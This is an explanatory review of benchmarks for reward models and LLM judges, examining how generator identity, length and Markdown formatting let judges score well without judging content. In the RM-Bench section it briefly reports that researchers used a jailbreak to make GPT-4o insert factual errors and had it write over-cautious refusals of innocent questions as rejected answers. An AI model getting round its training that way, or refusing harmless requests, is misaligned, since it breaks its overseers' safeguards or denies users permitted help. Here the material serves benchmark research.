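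The first dataset, PRISM, includes responses from 21 models. In the opening turn of a conversation, a user rates up to four responses drawn from these models, and the top-rated model writes all the candidates for later turns. Llama 3.3 70B wrote every response in the second dataset, Community Alignment. The team used a second model to predict the three quantities in the equation from features of each pair, and calculated how much each group of features contributed to the predictions.

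In PRISM, the identity of the models that wrote the responses mattered more than any other factor. Its average contribution for held-out pairs was 0.44 on the regression's scale, compared with 0.36 for length and complexity and 0.11 for how strongly the user had preferred the chosen response. The reward models never saw the names of the models that wrote the responses, so any effect of identity had to come through the text.

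The reward models ranked the 21 generators much as users did, with a rank correlation above 0.8. That alone isn't a flaw, since users may have liked some generators for good reasons. But when a popular generator lost, the reward models' performance dropped moderately on pairs they had trained on and much further on pairs they hadn't, especially when one of the least popular generators had won. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to associate each generator's habits with users' approval and memorised the exceptions.

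The reward models also generalised well to pairs in which the longer, more complex response won. The pairs they had to memorise often had very brief chosen responses, some of a single word. A reward model trained this way would do well on new pairs that fit the usual pattern and badly on pairs that go against it, much as the judges did on EmoPrefer.

Using a single generator removed this cue, but other quirks remained in the data. In Community Alignment, the reward models did worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these users had joined in a second wave of recruitment, and the team found no difference in their English or topics that would explain the gap. The reward models were still more accurate on Community Alignment than on PRISM (69% against 63%), so preferences between responses from one generator can be learned. The two datasets differ in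 too many other ways to attribute the higher accuracy to the single generator.

The team acknowledges that these results are associations. They did not edit the responses to test whether changing a generator's style would change the scores. The reward models were also small, with 1 billion parameters in the main experiment and 3 billion in a check that gave similar results. The study goes further than a probe of the data because it measures how trained reward models behave, but it shows only that their behaviour varies with generator identity.

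### Human against machine in RewardBench's mathematics

*AceMath* repeats a criticism of RewardBench's mathematics pairs from *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2024), in which Sunghwan Kim and colleagues introduced RewardMATH. People wrote every correct solution and GPT-4 wrote every wrong one, so the data plainly contain a shortcut, but it is less clear that reward models used it. Reward models tend to favour long, detailed answers, and the human solutions were typically shorter, so this tendency would have led the models to pick the wrong solution. To gain from the difference in style, a reward model would have to prefer terse human mathematics, perhaps because its training data also paired human solutions with machine errors. Testing a rule that always picks the shorter solution would have shown how strong the cue was. Rewriting the correct solutions,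 leaving the wrong ones unchanged, and running the reward models on the new pairs would have shown whether they used it.

Later work suggests that RewardMATH scores partly reflect mathematical ability. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) tested eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families and found a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on a standard mathematics test and their scores as judges on RewardMATH. A benchmark that rewards checking solutions should show such a correlation. But eight models from two families are a small sample, and without knowing the same correlation for RewardBench's own mathematics pairs, we can't attribute the result to the change in style.

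### Surface clues in RewardBench 2

Ravuru and Srivastava also searched RewardBench 2 for surface patterns, one subset at a time, using the same method as for MNLI. They report the strength of each pattern as an odds ratio, the odds of a label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means the pattern carries no information about the label.

| Subset | Patterns that passed the test | Examples, with odds ratios |
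|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | More than 300 words (6.4, rejected); more than three bullet points (6.1, rejected) |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic words such as "sorry" (25.5, chosen) |
| Math | 4 | "Let me help you solve this step by step" (22.7, chosen) |
| Factuality | 3 | Section headings (2.8, chosen) |
| Ties | 195 | A bulleted list of under ten words (4.4, chosen); much longer than the prompt (2.0, rejected) |
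| Precise Instruction Following | 0 | None of the 95 candidates |

Some of these patterns look like shortcuts. In Focus, the reported figures imply that nearly 60% of responses with 300 words or fewer are chosen, compared with 25% of all responses. A predictor could do well there by picking the shortest response. In Factuality, 47% of responses with section headings are chosen, although a heading is not evidence that the facts are right.

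The two clues are opposite, so a judge with the usual preference for long, heavily formatted answers would gain points on Factuality and lose them on Focus. Averaging across subsets would hide some of this, and two judges with the same total could have quite different preferences.

The apologies in Safety are harder to call spurious. When a prompt asks for something harmful, a refusal is often the right response, and refusals often begin with an apology. Ravuru and Srivastava found a similar case in film reviews. Words such as "excellent" and "terrible" predicted the label well because they were part of what it measured, but removing them while keeping the review's overall sentiment barely changed BERT's answers.

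The didactic opener in Math could be a phrase that one generator uses often. If so, it would indicate which model wrote the response, and only indirectly whether the response is correct. Checking which models wrote those responses would settle this. Ties also had some accidental correlations with topic, such as one between the chosen label and the names of the houses in *Harry Potter*.

No pattern passed in Precise Instruction Following, the domain where Malik and colleagues required all four responses to a prompt to come from the same model. We would expect this if generators' habits produce many of the clues in other domains. The result doesn't prove that, because the domain has only 160 prompts and the test could miss weak patterns. But four patterns passed in Math, which has 183 prompts, so the small size may not fully explain the result. Ravuru and Srivastava add that the subset could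 contain clues that their method can't express as a simple rule.

They ran this search on the data alone, with no judge, and tested each pattern separately instead of combining them into a single predictor. The search shows that RewardBench 2 contains surface clues, but it doesn't produce a figure comparable to the 65.8 for EmoPrefer or show whether any reward model on the leaderboard gained points from those clues.

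### Style probes when one model wrote both responses

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, ran style probes on a benchmark in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote both responses in every pair. The benchmark tests whether a judge can tell which answer suits a particular user. Each question comes with a list of points the user wants the answer to address. Gemini was given the list when writing the chosen response and told to avoid those points when writing the rejected one. The 2,830 pairs cover the arts, lifestyle and society.

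Knowing which model wrote a response doesn't help here, because one model wrote both. But that model can still write differently under different instructions, so the team trained two classifiers on style alone. One used the frequencies of 150 function words, such as articles and prepositions. The other used token count, sentence count, average sentence length, vocabulary variety and punctuation density. Across the three domains, the first was right 61% to 65% of the time and the second 62% to 65%, where chance is 50%.

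Ma and colleagues seem too generous to the benchmark when they take these figures as evidence that it has no exploitable stylistic shortcut. A predictor that uses only the frequency of words like "the" and "of" gets nearly two-thirds of the pairs right, so using one generator has not made the two sides alike in style. The six reward models that the team tested alongside these classifiers averaged between 60% and 68%, though the paper's main results give a wider range for the same six, 54% to 71%. On scores alone, the classifiers match the reward models here too.

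The comparison is less damaging than it was for EmoPrefer. The classifiers were trained on the benchmark's own labels and the reward models were not, so there is less reason to think the reward models learned the same cues. The content also determines the answer much more clearly. When the team gave Gemini the user's list of points, it picked the chosen response 98% to 99% of the time. That test is easy by design, because the same list guided the writing, but it shows that a judge with the right information can do far better than the style probes.

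In the main tests, the reward models saw neither the list nor the user's history, so they had no direct way of knowing what the user wanted. In this they resemble the classifiers that read only the hypothesis. Ma and colleagues explain the reward models' above-chance scores by an overlap between personal wishes and good advice in general. Human ratings fit this explanation. On a five-point scale, annotators gave chosen responses an average of 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6, so a judge could often pick the winner on general quality without knowing anything about the user.

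The team also tested the reward models directly by having another language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, paraphrase every response, changing vocabulary and sentence structure while keeping the meaning. If the reward models had been choosing by exact wording, their accuracy should have fallen. The changes ranged from −2.1 to +0.8 points, within the margin of error for all six reward models.

This is better evidence about the judges than the classifiers can give, but a paraphrase removes only some of a response's style. It can leave the length, order of points and amount of detail mostly unchanged. Sun and colleagues' classifier still identified the right model for most responses after a paraphrase. Running the two style classifiers again on the paraphrased pairs would show how much of the cue was left. If the classifiers still scored above 60%, the reward models' stable accuracy would be weak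 evidence of whether they rely on that cue.

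## What happens to scores and rankings when one model writes both responses?

Each of the 350 pairs in JudgeBench's main version has one right and one wrong response, both written by GPT-4o. Five leading reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard scored 59% to 64% on these pairs, while the best score on RewardBench's mathematics and code pairs was about 97%. JudgeBench changed several things besides who wrote the responses, so the gap can't be attributed to style alone.

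### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

Tan and colleagues reasoned that a model that gets a question right on some attempts and wrong on others will also have trouble telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Their procedure can turn any set of questions with checkable answers into pairs:

1. Collect hard questions. College-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro supply 154 of the final pairs, puzzles and competition problems from LiveBench supply 98 for reasoning and 56 for mathematics, and programming contests supply 42.
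2. Sample several responses to each question from one strong model, and check each response against the known answer or the program's tests.
3. Keep only the questions with at least one right and one wrong response.
4. Drop responses that failed the check only because of their format.
5. Pair a right response with a wrong one.

Tan and colleagues drew 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro and kept only the 347 that GPT-4o answered correctly in some responses and incorrectly in others. The benchmark therefore consists of questions at the edge of GPT-4o's ability.

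MMLU-Pro's automatic checker searches for the answer in a fixed pattern, so it can reject a correct answer that the model laid out differently. A judge could then pick the response labeled correct just by noticing the other's odd layout. The format check is meant to prevent this. GPT-4o mini also decided whether each response's answer was right regardless of format, and the team dropped any response on which the two checkers disagreed.

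Some faulty pairs may remain. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to compare the final answers in 610 JudgeBench pairs, and that model judged the two answers equivalent in 40 of them. If that model was right, even a perfect judge would lose some points.

The right responses average 562.29 tokens (words or parts of words) and the wrong ones 561.16. Tan and colleagues conclude that the design effectively removes the advantage of preferring longer answers. That is probably close to true but, as with AlpacaEval Length, equal averages don't guarantee equal lengths within each pair. Counting how often the right response is longer would be a more direct check.

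### Reading JudgeBench scores

LLM judges often favour a response because of its position, so Tan and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders. A judge earns a point if it picks the right response both times, or picks it once and calls a tie once. It earns nothing if its two answers conflict. A judge that chose at random each time would pick the right response twice in a quarter of the pairs and score 25%. One that always picked the first response would score zero. Order can't affect reward models, so their chance level is still 50%.

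| Judge | Kind | Score |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | LLM judge | 80.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | LLM judge | 73.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | LLM judge | 64.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Reward model | 64.29 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Reward model | 62.29 |
| Skywork's Llama 3.1 70B judge | Fine-tuned LLM judge | 57.43 |
| GPT-4o, writing its own answer first | LLM judge | 56.57 |
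| Skywork's Llama 3.1 8B judge | Fine-tuned LLM judge | 53.43 |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | LLM judge | 50.86 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned LLM judge | 25.14 |

Tan and colleagues use 50% as the chance level for every judge and find that reward models generally do better than LLM judges. The scoring rule explains part of this difference. Skywork's 8B judge never returned a tie, and on 18.86% of the pairs it was right in one order and wrong in the other. A test with a single random order would have given it credit for about half of those pairs, raising its score to 62.9%, almost the same as the 62.3% for Skywork's reward model of the same size. The 70B judge would have scored 66.6%, above every reward model in the paper.

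Lai and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. They showed each pair in one order, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50%. Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.3% in their test but 40.9% in Tan and colleagues' test. The two teams also used different prompts, so the scoring rule may not account for the whole difference.

Scores published in 2026 for small models are in the same range as the earlier ones. The seven open models that Lai and colleagues tested, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, scored between 51% and 63%. *AdaJudge* reports 66.0% for reward models built on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, against 64.3% for the best older reward model in its comparison. That lead is six of the 350 pairs, well within the margin of error. These results don't show how the strongest LLM judges of 2026 would do, and o3-mini's 80.86% suggests that models able to reason at length do much better on the benchmark.

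Lai and colleagues also built a harder version, JudgeBench-Pro, by having a language model rewrite the wrong responses to appeal to known biases. They kept only the rewritten pairs that the model Qwen3-32B got wrong whichever response came first, then removed faulty pairs by hand, leaving 1,178. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of these and Doubao-Seed-1.6 on 20.4%. These error rates would be lower on ordinary pairs, because the pairs were selected because Qwen3-32B misjudged them. JudgeBench-Pro also no longer has the same writer for both responses, since only the wrong one was rewritten.

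### Why the drop from RewardBench doesn't measure style

RewardBench's code pairs are the clearest reason to doubt that removing style cues explains the lower scores on JudgeBench. The two programs in each RewardBench pair are nearly identical, so they differ very little in style, yet the top reward models do very well on them. On JudgeBench's coding pairs, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50%. Removing a cue that was barely present in RewardBench's code pairs can't cause a drop that large.

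The questions are also harder. Tan and colleagues tested four models on both solving the JudgeBench questions and judging the responses. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and scored 56.6% as a judge, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 64.6% and 64.3%. A judge that can't work out the answer has little basis for choosing between two plausible attempts, whoever wrote them. The two scores differ more within individual subjects. GPT-4o was better at solving the coding problems than at judging them (74% against 60%), but worse at solving the mathematics problems (59% against 75%).

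Scores also fall when the two responses are closer in quality. In JudgeBench, the same strong model writes both the right and the wrong answer, and the two may differ by only a single mistake.

Finally, some reward models may have been trained on RewardBench's material. Tan and colleagues consider this a likely reason for the 97%, because many developers train reward models on PRM800K, a large set of graded mathematics solutions. This could raise the older scores even if style had no effect.

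Measuring the effect of style would require changing only who wrote the responses, while keeping the judges, the difficulty of the questions and the size of the quality differences the same. No benchmark fully does this, but two from 2026 come closer than a comparison of JudgeBench with RewardBench.

### Same-model and different-model pairs in one benchmark

*Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced M-JudgeBench, which tests judge models on questions about images. Four models answered each question several times with step-by-step reasoning and different amounts of randomness. GPT-4.1 extracted the final answers and compared them with the known answers. The team then paired right responses with wrong ones, either from the same model or from two different models, and did this separately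 for short and long reasoning.

The table gives the percentage of pairs each judge got right. The average covers all 20 judges, including two models the team ran with and without extended reasoning.

| Judge | Short, same model | Short, different models | Long, same model | Long, different models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.6 | 87.2 | 70.0 | 72.5 |
| GPT-5, without extended reasoning | 61.0 | 72.7 | 56.7 | 61.1 |
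| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57.7 | 80.8 | 58.8 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 57.4 | 58.6 | 53.1 | 60.6 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 52.5 | 68.7 | 41.5 | 33.2 |
| Average of 20 judges | 55.9 | 66.2 | 54.4 | 55.6 |

With short reasoning, all 20 judges did better when different models wrote the responses, by 10 points on average, but the gain varied widely. Qwen3-VL-8B and GPT-4.1 mini were level on same-model pairs but 22 points apart on different-model pairs. Between same-model and different-model pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B rose from seventh to second among the 20 judges, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from eighth to seventeenth.

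With long reasoning, the average gain was only 1.2 points, and six of the 20 judges did worse on different-model pairs. The reported percentages imply 297 to 404 pairs in each setting, so for any one judge, a difference of less than about seven points could be due to chance. Most of the long-reasoning differences are smaller than that.

Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores on same-model pairs to the need to find subtle errors without help from style. That may be part of the reason, but the two sets of pairs can also differ in other ways. In their printed example of a different-model pair, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the right answer and GPT-4.1 the wrong one. If the stronger model often supplied the right answer, the wrong answers in those pairs may have been worse, and so easier to spot from their content. The questions may also differ. Pairing the responses to one fixed set of questions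 both within and across models would remove that uncertainty.

The gain for long reasoning may be small because style gave judges little help there. Only two of the four models, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V, wrote the long responses. If each model's responses were correct about half the time, recognising their styles wouldn't help a judge. Counting how often each model wrote the chosen response, separately for short and long reasoning, would test this.

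Another part of M-JudgeBench shows that pairs can be alike in style and still be easy to judge. It uses questions that several models answered correctly. A language model added a small mistake to the reasoning in one response of each pair and left the final answer unchanged. GPT-5 without extended reasoning picked the unedited response 96% of the time when the mistake was about the image and 98% of the time when it was a flaw in logic, compared with 61% accuracy on short same-model pairs. The edits can also affect style. In one printed example, the edited description of a mitochondrion is wordier and full of odd qualifications. Even so, the high scores suggest that the difficulty of the question and the visibility of the error matter at least as much as similarity in style.

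### How a preference for length changes a ranking

M-JudgeBench also tests one element of style, length, directly by pairing long reasoning with short. The short response is right in 325 pairs, and the long one is right in another 325. GPT-4.1 judged 33.5% of the first group correctly and 79.4% of the second. Qwen3-VL-4B did better on the first group, with 76.9% correct compared with 40.3% on the second.

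Averaged over both groups, the two judges score almost the same, at 56.5% and 58.6%. But if a benchmark took its pairs from a strong model that writes at length and a weaker one that doesn't, the long response might be right 80% of the time. With the same accuracy in each group, GPT-4.1 would then score 70.2% and Qwen3-VL-4B 47.6%, a gap of nearly 23 points caused by the mix of pairs.

The team also tested the judges on questions that every model they sampled had failed. For each question, they paired a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a wrong answer that had full reasoning. Seventeen of the 20 judges picked the bare answer less than 10% of the time. A preference for worked reasoning must account for some of this, but the questions were also very hard, and a judge that made the same mistake as the other models would prefer the wrong answer because of its content.

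### What generator identity predicts in video benchmarks

Video reward models score clips from video generators, and developers use the scores to train those generators. Benchmarks for these reward models usually pair clips from different generators and ask people which clip is better. *IsoVRBench* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a simple rule could score on three of these benchmarks without access to any video.

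The rule is a form of generator prior. It picks whichever of the two generators won more of their head-to-head comparisons in four-fifths of the data. The team tested it on the remaining fifth and repeated this until every pair had been tested. The next table compares the rule with VideoReward, which had the highest average of nine reward models on the team's own benchmark, and with the best of the nine on each older benchmark.

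| Benchmark | Generators | Identity rule | VideoReward | Best reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 12 | 77.4 | 73.2 | 77.5 (UnifiedReward-2.0-8B) |
| GenAI-Bench | 10 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 80.8 (UnifiedReward-Flex-9B) |
| VBench-2.0 | 4 | 78.2 | 50.6 | 66.2 (VideoScore v1 and v1.1) |

The rule works because some generators win far more often than others. On VideoGen-RewardBench, Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons and EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. Most of the nine reward models score below the rule. UnifiedReward-2.0-8B beats it by a tenth of a point on VideoGen-RewardBench. On GenAI-Bench, both UnifiedReward models beat it by more than six points and PickScore ties with it. No reward model beats it on VBench-2.0.

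A score above the rule's is some evidence that a reward model uses more than generator identity, since identity alone is unlikely to produce a score that high. A lower score doesn't show that the model relies on identity, and the rule has an advantage because it is fitted to each benchmark's own labels. Much of the rule's success may also reflect real quality, since people presumably prefer Kling's clips because they look better.

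Some more direct evidence comes from VideoReward. Li and colleagues compared each generator's win rate on VBench-2.0 according to people with its win rate according to VideoReward's scores. Two of the four generators had appeared in VideoReward's training data, and its scores gave both higher win rates than people did. They gave the other two lower win rates. CogVideo won 28.1% of its comparisons according to people and 40.9% according to VideoReward, much closer to its 44.8% in the training data. VideoReward's scores for the newer CogVideo clips seem to reflect how older ones fared in that data. With only four generators, though, Li and colleagues put the probability of such a pattern arising by chance at one in eight.

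### Eight ways to make a worse video

Their own benchmark, IsoVRBench, replaces human labels with planned changes. The team generated a clip, called the anchor, and made a worse version by changing one thing, so the anchor is always the right choice. There are eight kinds of change with 1,000 pairs each:

- Two reuse the anchor's own frames. One cuts the clip into six segments and puts them in a different order, and the other repeats frames to make the motion stutter.
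- Three make new footage with the same generator. One regenerates the motion between fixed frames, one alters a detail in the prompt, and one gives the generator 8 processing steps instead of 50, which lowers the visual quality.
- Three use a weaker generator. Two of them render the prompt from scratch with different weak generators, and one starts a weak generator from the anchor's first frame.

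The same generator therefore produced both sides of each pair in the first five kinds. To check that people can see the differences, the team showed raters 45 pairs of each kind. The raters agreed with the intended label on 347 of the 360 pairs, including every pair in which the frames were out of order.

The test covered nine reward models and two general vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-VL-8B. The table shows their accuracy and rank on the weaker-generator pairs, averaged over the three kinds, and on two kinds of same-generator pair. Ties count as wrong, so a model that often rates both clips equally can score below 50% without preferring the worse one.

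| Judge | Weaker generator | Fewer processing steps | Reordered frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 81.3 (1st) | 68.0 (9th) | 45.0 (8th) |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 79.7 (2nd) | 77.4 (4th) | 47.7 (7th) |
| VideoScore v1 | 78.2 (3rd) | 80.5 (1st) | 49.5 (6th) |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 77.6 (4th) | 76.8 (6th) | 52.6 (5th) |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 77.2 (5th) | 70.2 (8th) | 54.2 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 (6th) | 77.1 (5th) | 58.9 (2nd) |
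| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.8 (7th) | 73.5 (7th) | 57.1 (3rd) |
| VideoReward | 72.1 (8th) | 78.5 (3rd) | 60.8 (1st) |
| VisionReward | 71.2 (9th) | 80.0 (2nd) | 27.7 (10th) |
| VideoScore2 | 52.5 (10th) | 47.6 (10th) | 38.2 (9th) |
| LiFT | 22.7 (11th) | 22.8 (11th) | 11.9 (11th) |

The order of the top eight judges on weaker-generator pairs almost exactly reverses on reordered frames. PickScore goes from first to eighth, and VideoReward goes from eighth to first. Excluding LiFT, which ties on 61% of pairs, the correlation between judges' scores on the two tests is 0.40, which is not distinguishable from zero with so few judges. Including LiFT raises the correlation to 0.79 because it scores badly on both tests.

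This reversal is weak evidence about style, because reordering tests a different ability. PickScore scores frames one at a time, so it can't detect a change in their order, however well it judges a picture. Giving each judge as many frames as it could take, instead of four, raised accuracy on reordered clips by an average of only 1.5 points. VideoReward gained the most and reached 66.1%.

Reducing the processing steps is a fairer comparison because it tests visual quality, which a weaker generator also lowers. The ranking still changes, with PickScore ninth and VideoReward third, and the rank correlation between the first two columns is only 0.27. Without the two weakest judges, the correlation among the other nine is slightly negative. The comparison still isn't an exact match, because a weaker generator can also get the motion wrong or miss parts of the prompt. Ranks also depend on how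 ties are handled. When Li and colleagues left ties out, VisionReward moved from seventh to second among the nine reward models on the average of all eight kinds.

### Separating the quality gap from the generator

Reward models' scores also depend on the size of the quality difference. Li and colleagues narrowed that difference by making the worse clips with 16 processing steps instead of 8. With ties excluded, eight of the nine reward models scored 7 to 14 points lower on the 16-step version. The generator, prompt and random seed stayed the same, so generator style can't explain the drop. A similar effect could account for a good part of the fall in scores from RewardBench to JudgeBench.

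A weaker generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, made the worse clip in two of the three kinds of pair, working from the prompt alone in one and starting from the anchor's first frame in the other. The shared frame made the two clips look more alike, since they began with the same setting, subject and colours. Raters found both kinds equally easy, agreeing with 98% of the labels in each. Ten of the eleven judges did worse with the shared frame, by 4 points for VideoReward, 15 for PickScore and 32 for VisionReward. LiFT's score hardly changed.

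This is the study's best evidence that judges benefit from differences in overall appearance when the clips come from different generators, because the pair of generators stays the same and people see the right answer just as easily. It doesn't isolate appearance as the cue, though, because a good first frame probably also improves the weaker clip. Raters already agree with 98% of the labels, so their agreement can't show whether the quality gap has shrunk slightly. More ties may also account for part of VisionReward's drop.

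All the judges except LiFT did worse on clips from the weakest of the three generators, which has 1.3 billion parameters, than on clips that Wan2.2-TI2V-5B made from the same kind of prompt. VideoReward's accuracy was 64.9% on the weakest generator's clips and 77.9% on Wan2.2-TI2V-5B's. This is hard to explain by quality alone, because the weakest generator should have been the easiest to beat, and raters agreed with every label for it. The judges may reward something about the look of its clips, though the study didn't test what it was.

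The older benchmarks mostly reward telling generators apart. GenAI-Bench ranks the nine reward models in exactly the same order as the pairs that compare the anchor with a clip Wan2.2-TI2V-5B made from the prompt alone. The ranking for reordered frames did not reliably match that of any of five published benchmarks, including two that other teams designed to test understanding of time.

### Training on the controlled pairs

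Li and colleagues also used planned changes to make 160,000 training pairs, with different prompts from the benchmark. They trained one reward model, IsoVRM-Q2, on these pairs alone. Another, IsoVRM-VR, started from VideoReward, which had already been trained on human preferences. The next table gives their accuracy on human-labelled benchmarks, excluding ties.

| Benchmark | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
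|---|---|---|---|
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 73.2 | 71.5 | 73.3 |
| GenAI-Bench | 69.9 | 67.9 | 68.2 |
| VBench-2.0 | 56.3 | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| MJ-Bench-Video | 66.4 | 61.2 | 69.0 |

VideoReward's figure for VBench-2.0 is higher here than in the comparison with the identity rule because this test covers 11,029 pairs and the earlier one used 2,494.

IsoVRM-Q2 was trained without human labels but still came within two points of VideoReward on the first two benchmarks. When the team removed the pairs with weaker generators from its training data, its score on VideoGen-RewardBench fell only from 71.5 to 69.6. Every remaining training pair had the same generator on both sides, so the model couldn't learn from the labels which generators people like. It still predicted nearly 70% of human choices between generators, which suggests that a good part of what the identity rule captures is visible quality.

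The improvement on VBench-2.0 could come from separating the generators more sharply rather than from judging individual clips better. Always picking the more popular generator scores 78.2% on this benchmark, so sharper separation would raise accuracy by itself. IsoVRM-VR does exaggerate the human ranking of the four generators. People preferred Kling in 64.6% of its comparisons and CogVideo in 28.1%, while IsoVRM-VR's scores favoured them in 81.2% and 9.7%. Li and colleagues instead present the improvement as a sign that controlled pairs avoid the generator shortcut, because IsoVRM-VR no longer follows the ranking in VideoReward's training data. IsoVRM-VR's accuracy on counter-stereotypical pairs would help to tell these explanations apart.

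In a final experiment, the team trained a video generator three times, with a different reward model each time. People then compared the clips for 80 prompts in three rounds. The generator trained with IsoVRM-Q2 won 55.4% of its comparisons, the one trained with IsoVRM-VR won 51.2%, and the one trained with VideoReward won 43.3%. Agreement between rounds was only 59%, so the preferences were weak. The order was different on VBench-2.0's automatic tests, where the generator trained with IsoVRM-VR scored highest, with 51.5 against 49.0 for the one trained with VideoReward. That lead depends on one of the 18 tests, consistency between camera views, and without it the generator trained with VideoReward is ahead.

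## How far does formatting move a judge when the generator is held fixed?

When one model writes both responses in a pair, a judge can't choose between them by recognising the author, but formatting can still sway it, such as when one answer has headings and bullet points and the other is a plain paragraph. RM-Bench tests for this by showing reward models the same right and wrong answers in several styles and checking whether their choices change.

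### Nine pairings for each prompt

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a right and a wrong response to most of them, with a different method for each kind of prompt:

- Chat (129 prompts): GPT-4o answered factual questions. The team then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training, to make it insert factual errors into its own answers. Human annotators checked both versions.
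- Mathematics (529) and code (228): as in JudgeBench, the team sampled several GPT-4o responses and kept one right and one wrong.
- Safety, prompts to answer (157): these are innocent questions that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. GPT-4o wrote a normal answer for the chosen response and, under instruction to be over-cautious, a refusal for the rejected one.
- Safety, prompts to refuse (284): GPT-4o wrote the refusals, but an uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the harmful answers.

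So in 21% of the prompts, the two responses come from different models.

By default, GPT-4o writes long answers with Markdown, the plain-text symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. Liu and colleagues used these answers as the most elaborate of three styles. They had GPT-4o remove the Markdown without changing the content to make a detailed plain-text version, then summarise that version to make a concise one. In chat, the right answers average 423 tokens with Markdown, 351 in detailed plain text and 40 in the concise version (the detailed wrong answers are somewhat longer). In code, the averages are 664, 628 and 503, so the concise version is much closer in length to the other two.

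Each style of the right answer meets each style of the wrong one, which makes nine pairings:

| Right answer | Against a concise wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

*Easy accuracy* is the average over the three pairings in which the right answer has the more elaborate style. *Normal accuracy* is the average over the three in which the styles match, and *Hard accuracy* is the average over the three in which the wrong answer is more elaborate. The overall score is the average of these three measures, with chat, mathematics, code and safety weighted equally.

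Only one Easy pairing and one Hard pairing isolate the effect of Markdown, by comparing a detailed answer that uses it with a detailed answer that doesn't. The answers in the other pairings also differ in length and amount of information, so a gap between Easy and Hard accuracy reflects length as well as formatting.

### What the three scores measure

Each style appears equally often among the correct and incorrect responses, so a consistent style preference doesn't raise a judge's overall score. A judge that always picked the more elaborate response, and guessed when the styles matched, would score 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard, for an average of 50%.

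Real reward models also respond to content. Suppose a reward model scores the right answer higher than the wrong one by $m$ when both have the same style, and adds a bonus $s$ for the more elaborate style. It then picks the right answer when

$$\text{Normal: } m > 0 \qquad \text{Easy: } m + s > 0 \qquad \text{Hard: } m - s > 0$$

Normal accuracy doesn't depend on $s$, so it is the best of the three measures of whether the model can distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. A bonus for elaborate answers raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy, and a penalty does the opposite.

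Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best average score of the reward models in Liu and colleagues' 2024 results, at 70.1%. It scored 74.7% on Normal pairs, where the two responses match in style. It scored 14 points higher on Easy pairs (89.0%), where the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 28 points lower on Hard pairs (46.6%), where the wrong answer has it. If style had no effect, all three scores would be about 74.7%.

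Liu and colleagues point out that 46.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing. This reward model is better than chance at spotting errors, since it picks the right answer in nearly three-quarters of the pairs with matching styles, so the low score suggests that style often outweighs the error. Of the 20 best reward models in the paper, 19 did better on Easy than on Hard, and 13 were below 50% on Hard.

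Averages across domains hide large differences. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and reported its scores for each kind of prompt:

| Prompts | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 | 73.2 | 29.9 |
| Code | 73.0 | 52.2 | 29.1 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 | 60.6 | 21.4 |
| Safety, to answer | 96.3 | 92.2 | 74.9 |
| Safety, to refuse | 99.1 | 98.6 | 96.9 |
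| Overall | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |

Style makes almost no difference on prompts that the model should refuse, where a different model wrote the rejected responses. The change of generator may help the reward model there, but a refusal is also easy to tell apart from harmful instructions by content. Either way, leaving these prompts out would lower this reward model's Hard accuracy from 42.4% to 38.8%.

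Code is at the other extreme. When the two programs match in style, the reward model barely beats guessing, but when their styles differ, its accuracy ranges from 29% to 73% depending on which program has the more elaborate presentation. A judge that can't find the bug picks the winner by style in many of the pairs.

Scoring correctness separately from verbosity doesn't solve this. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward does so, but when Liu and colleagues plotted both scores, the correctness scores separated right from wrong responses only in the safety domain. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong responses largely overlapped.

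### A high Hard score can come from the opposite bias

SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct had the best Hard accuracy of those 20 reward models, 69.4%, but the worst Easy accuracy, 57.5%, and it ranked fourteenth on Normal, with 67.6%. The simplest explanation is that it prefers short, plain answers, which would make $s$ negative. On Hard accuracy alone, it would appear to be the best of the 20 at judging content rather than style.

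A preference for short text can arise without any judgement of quality. Several models in Liu and colleagues' test are chat models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that adjusts a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is, apart from a term that is the same for every response to the prompt,

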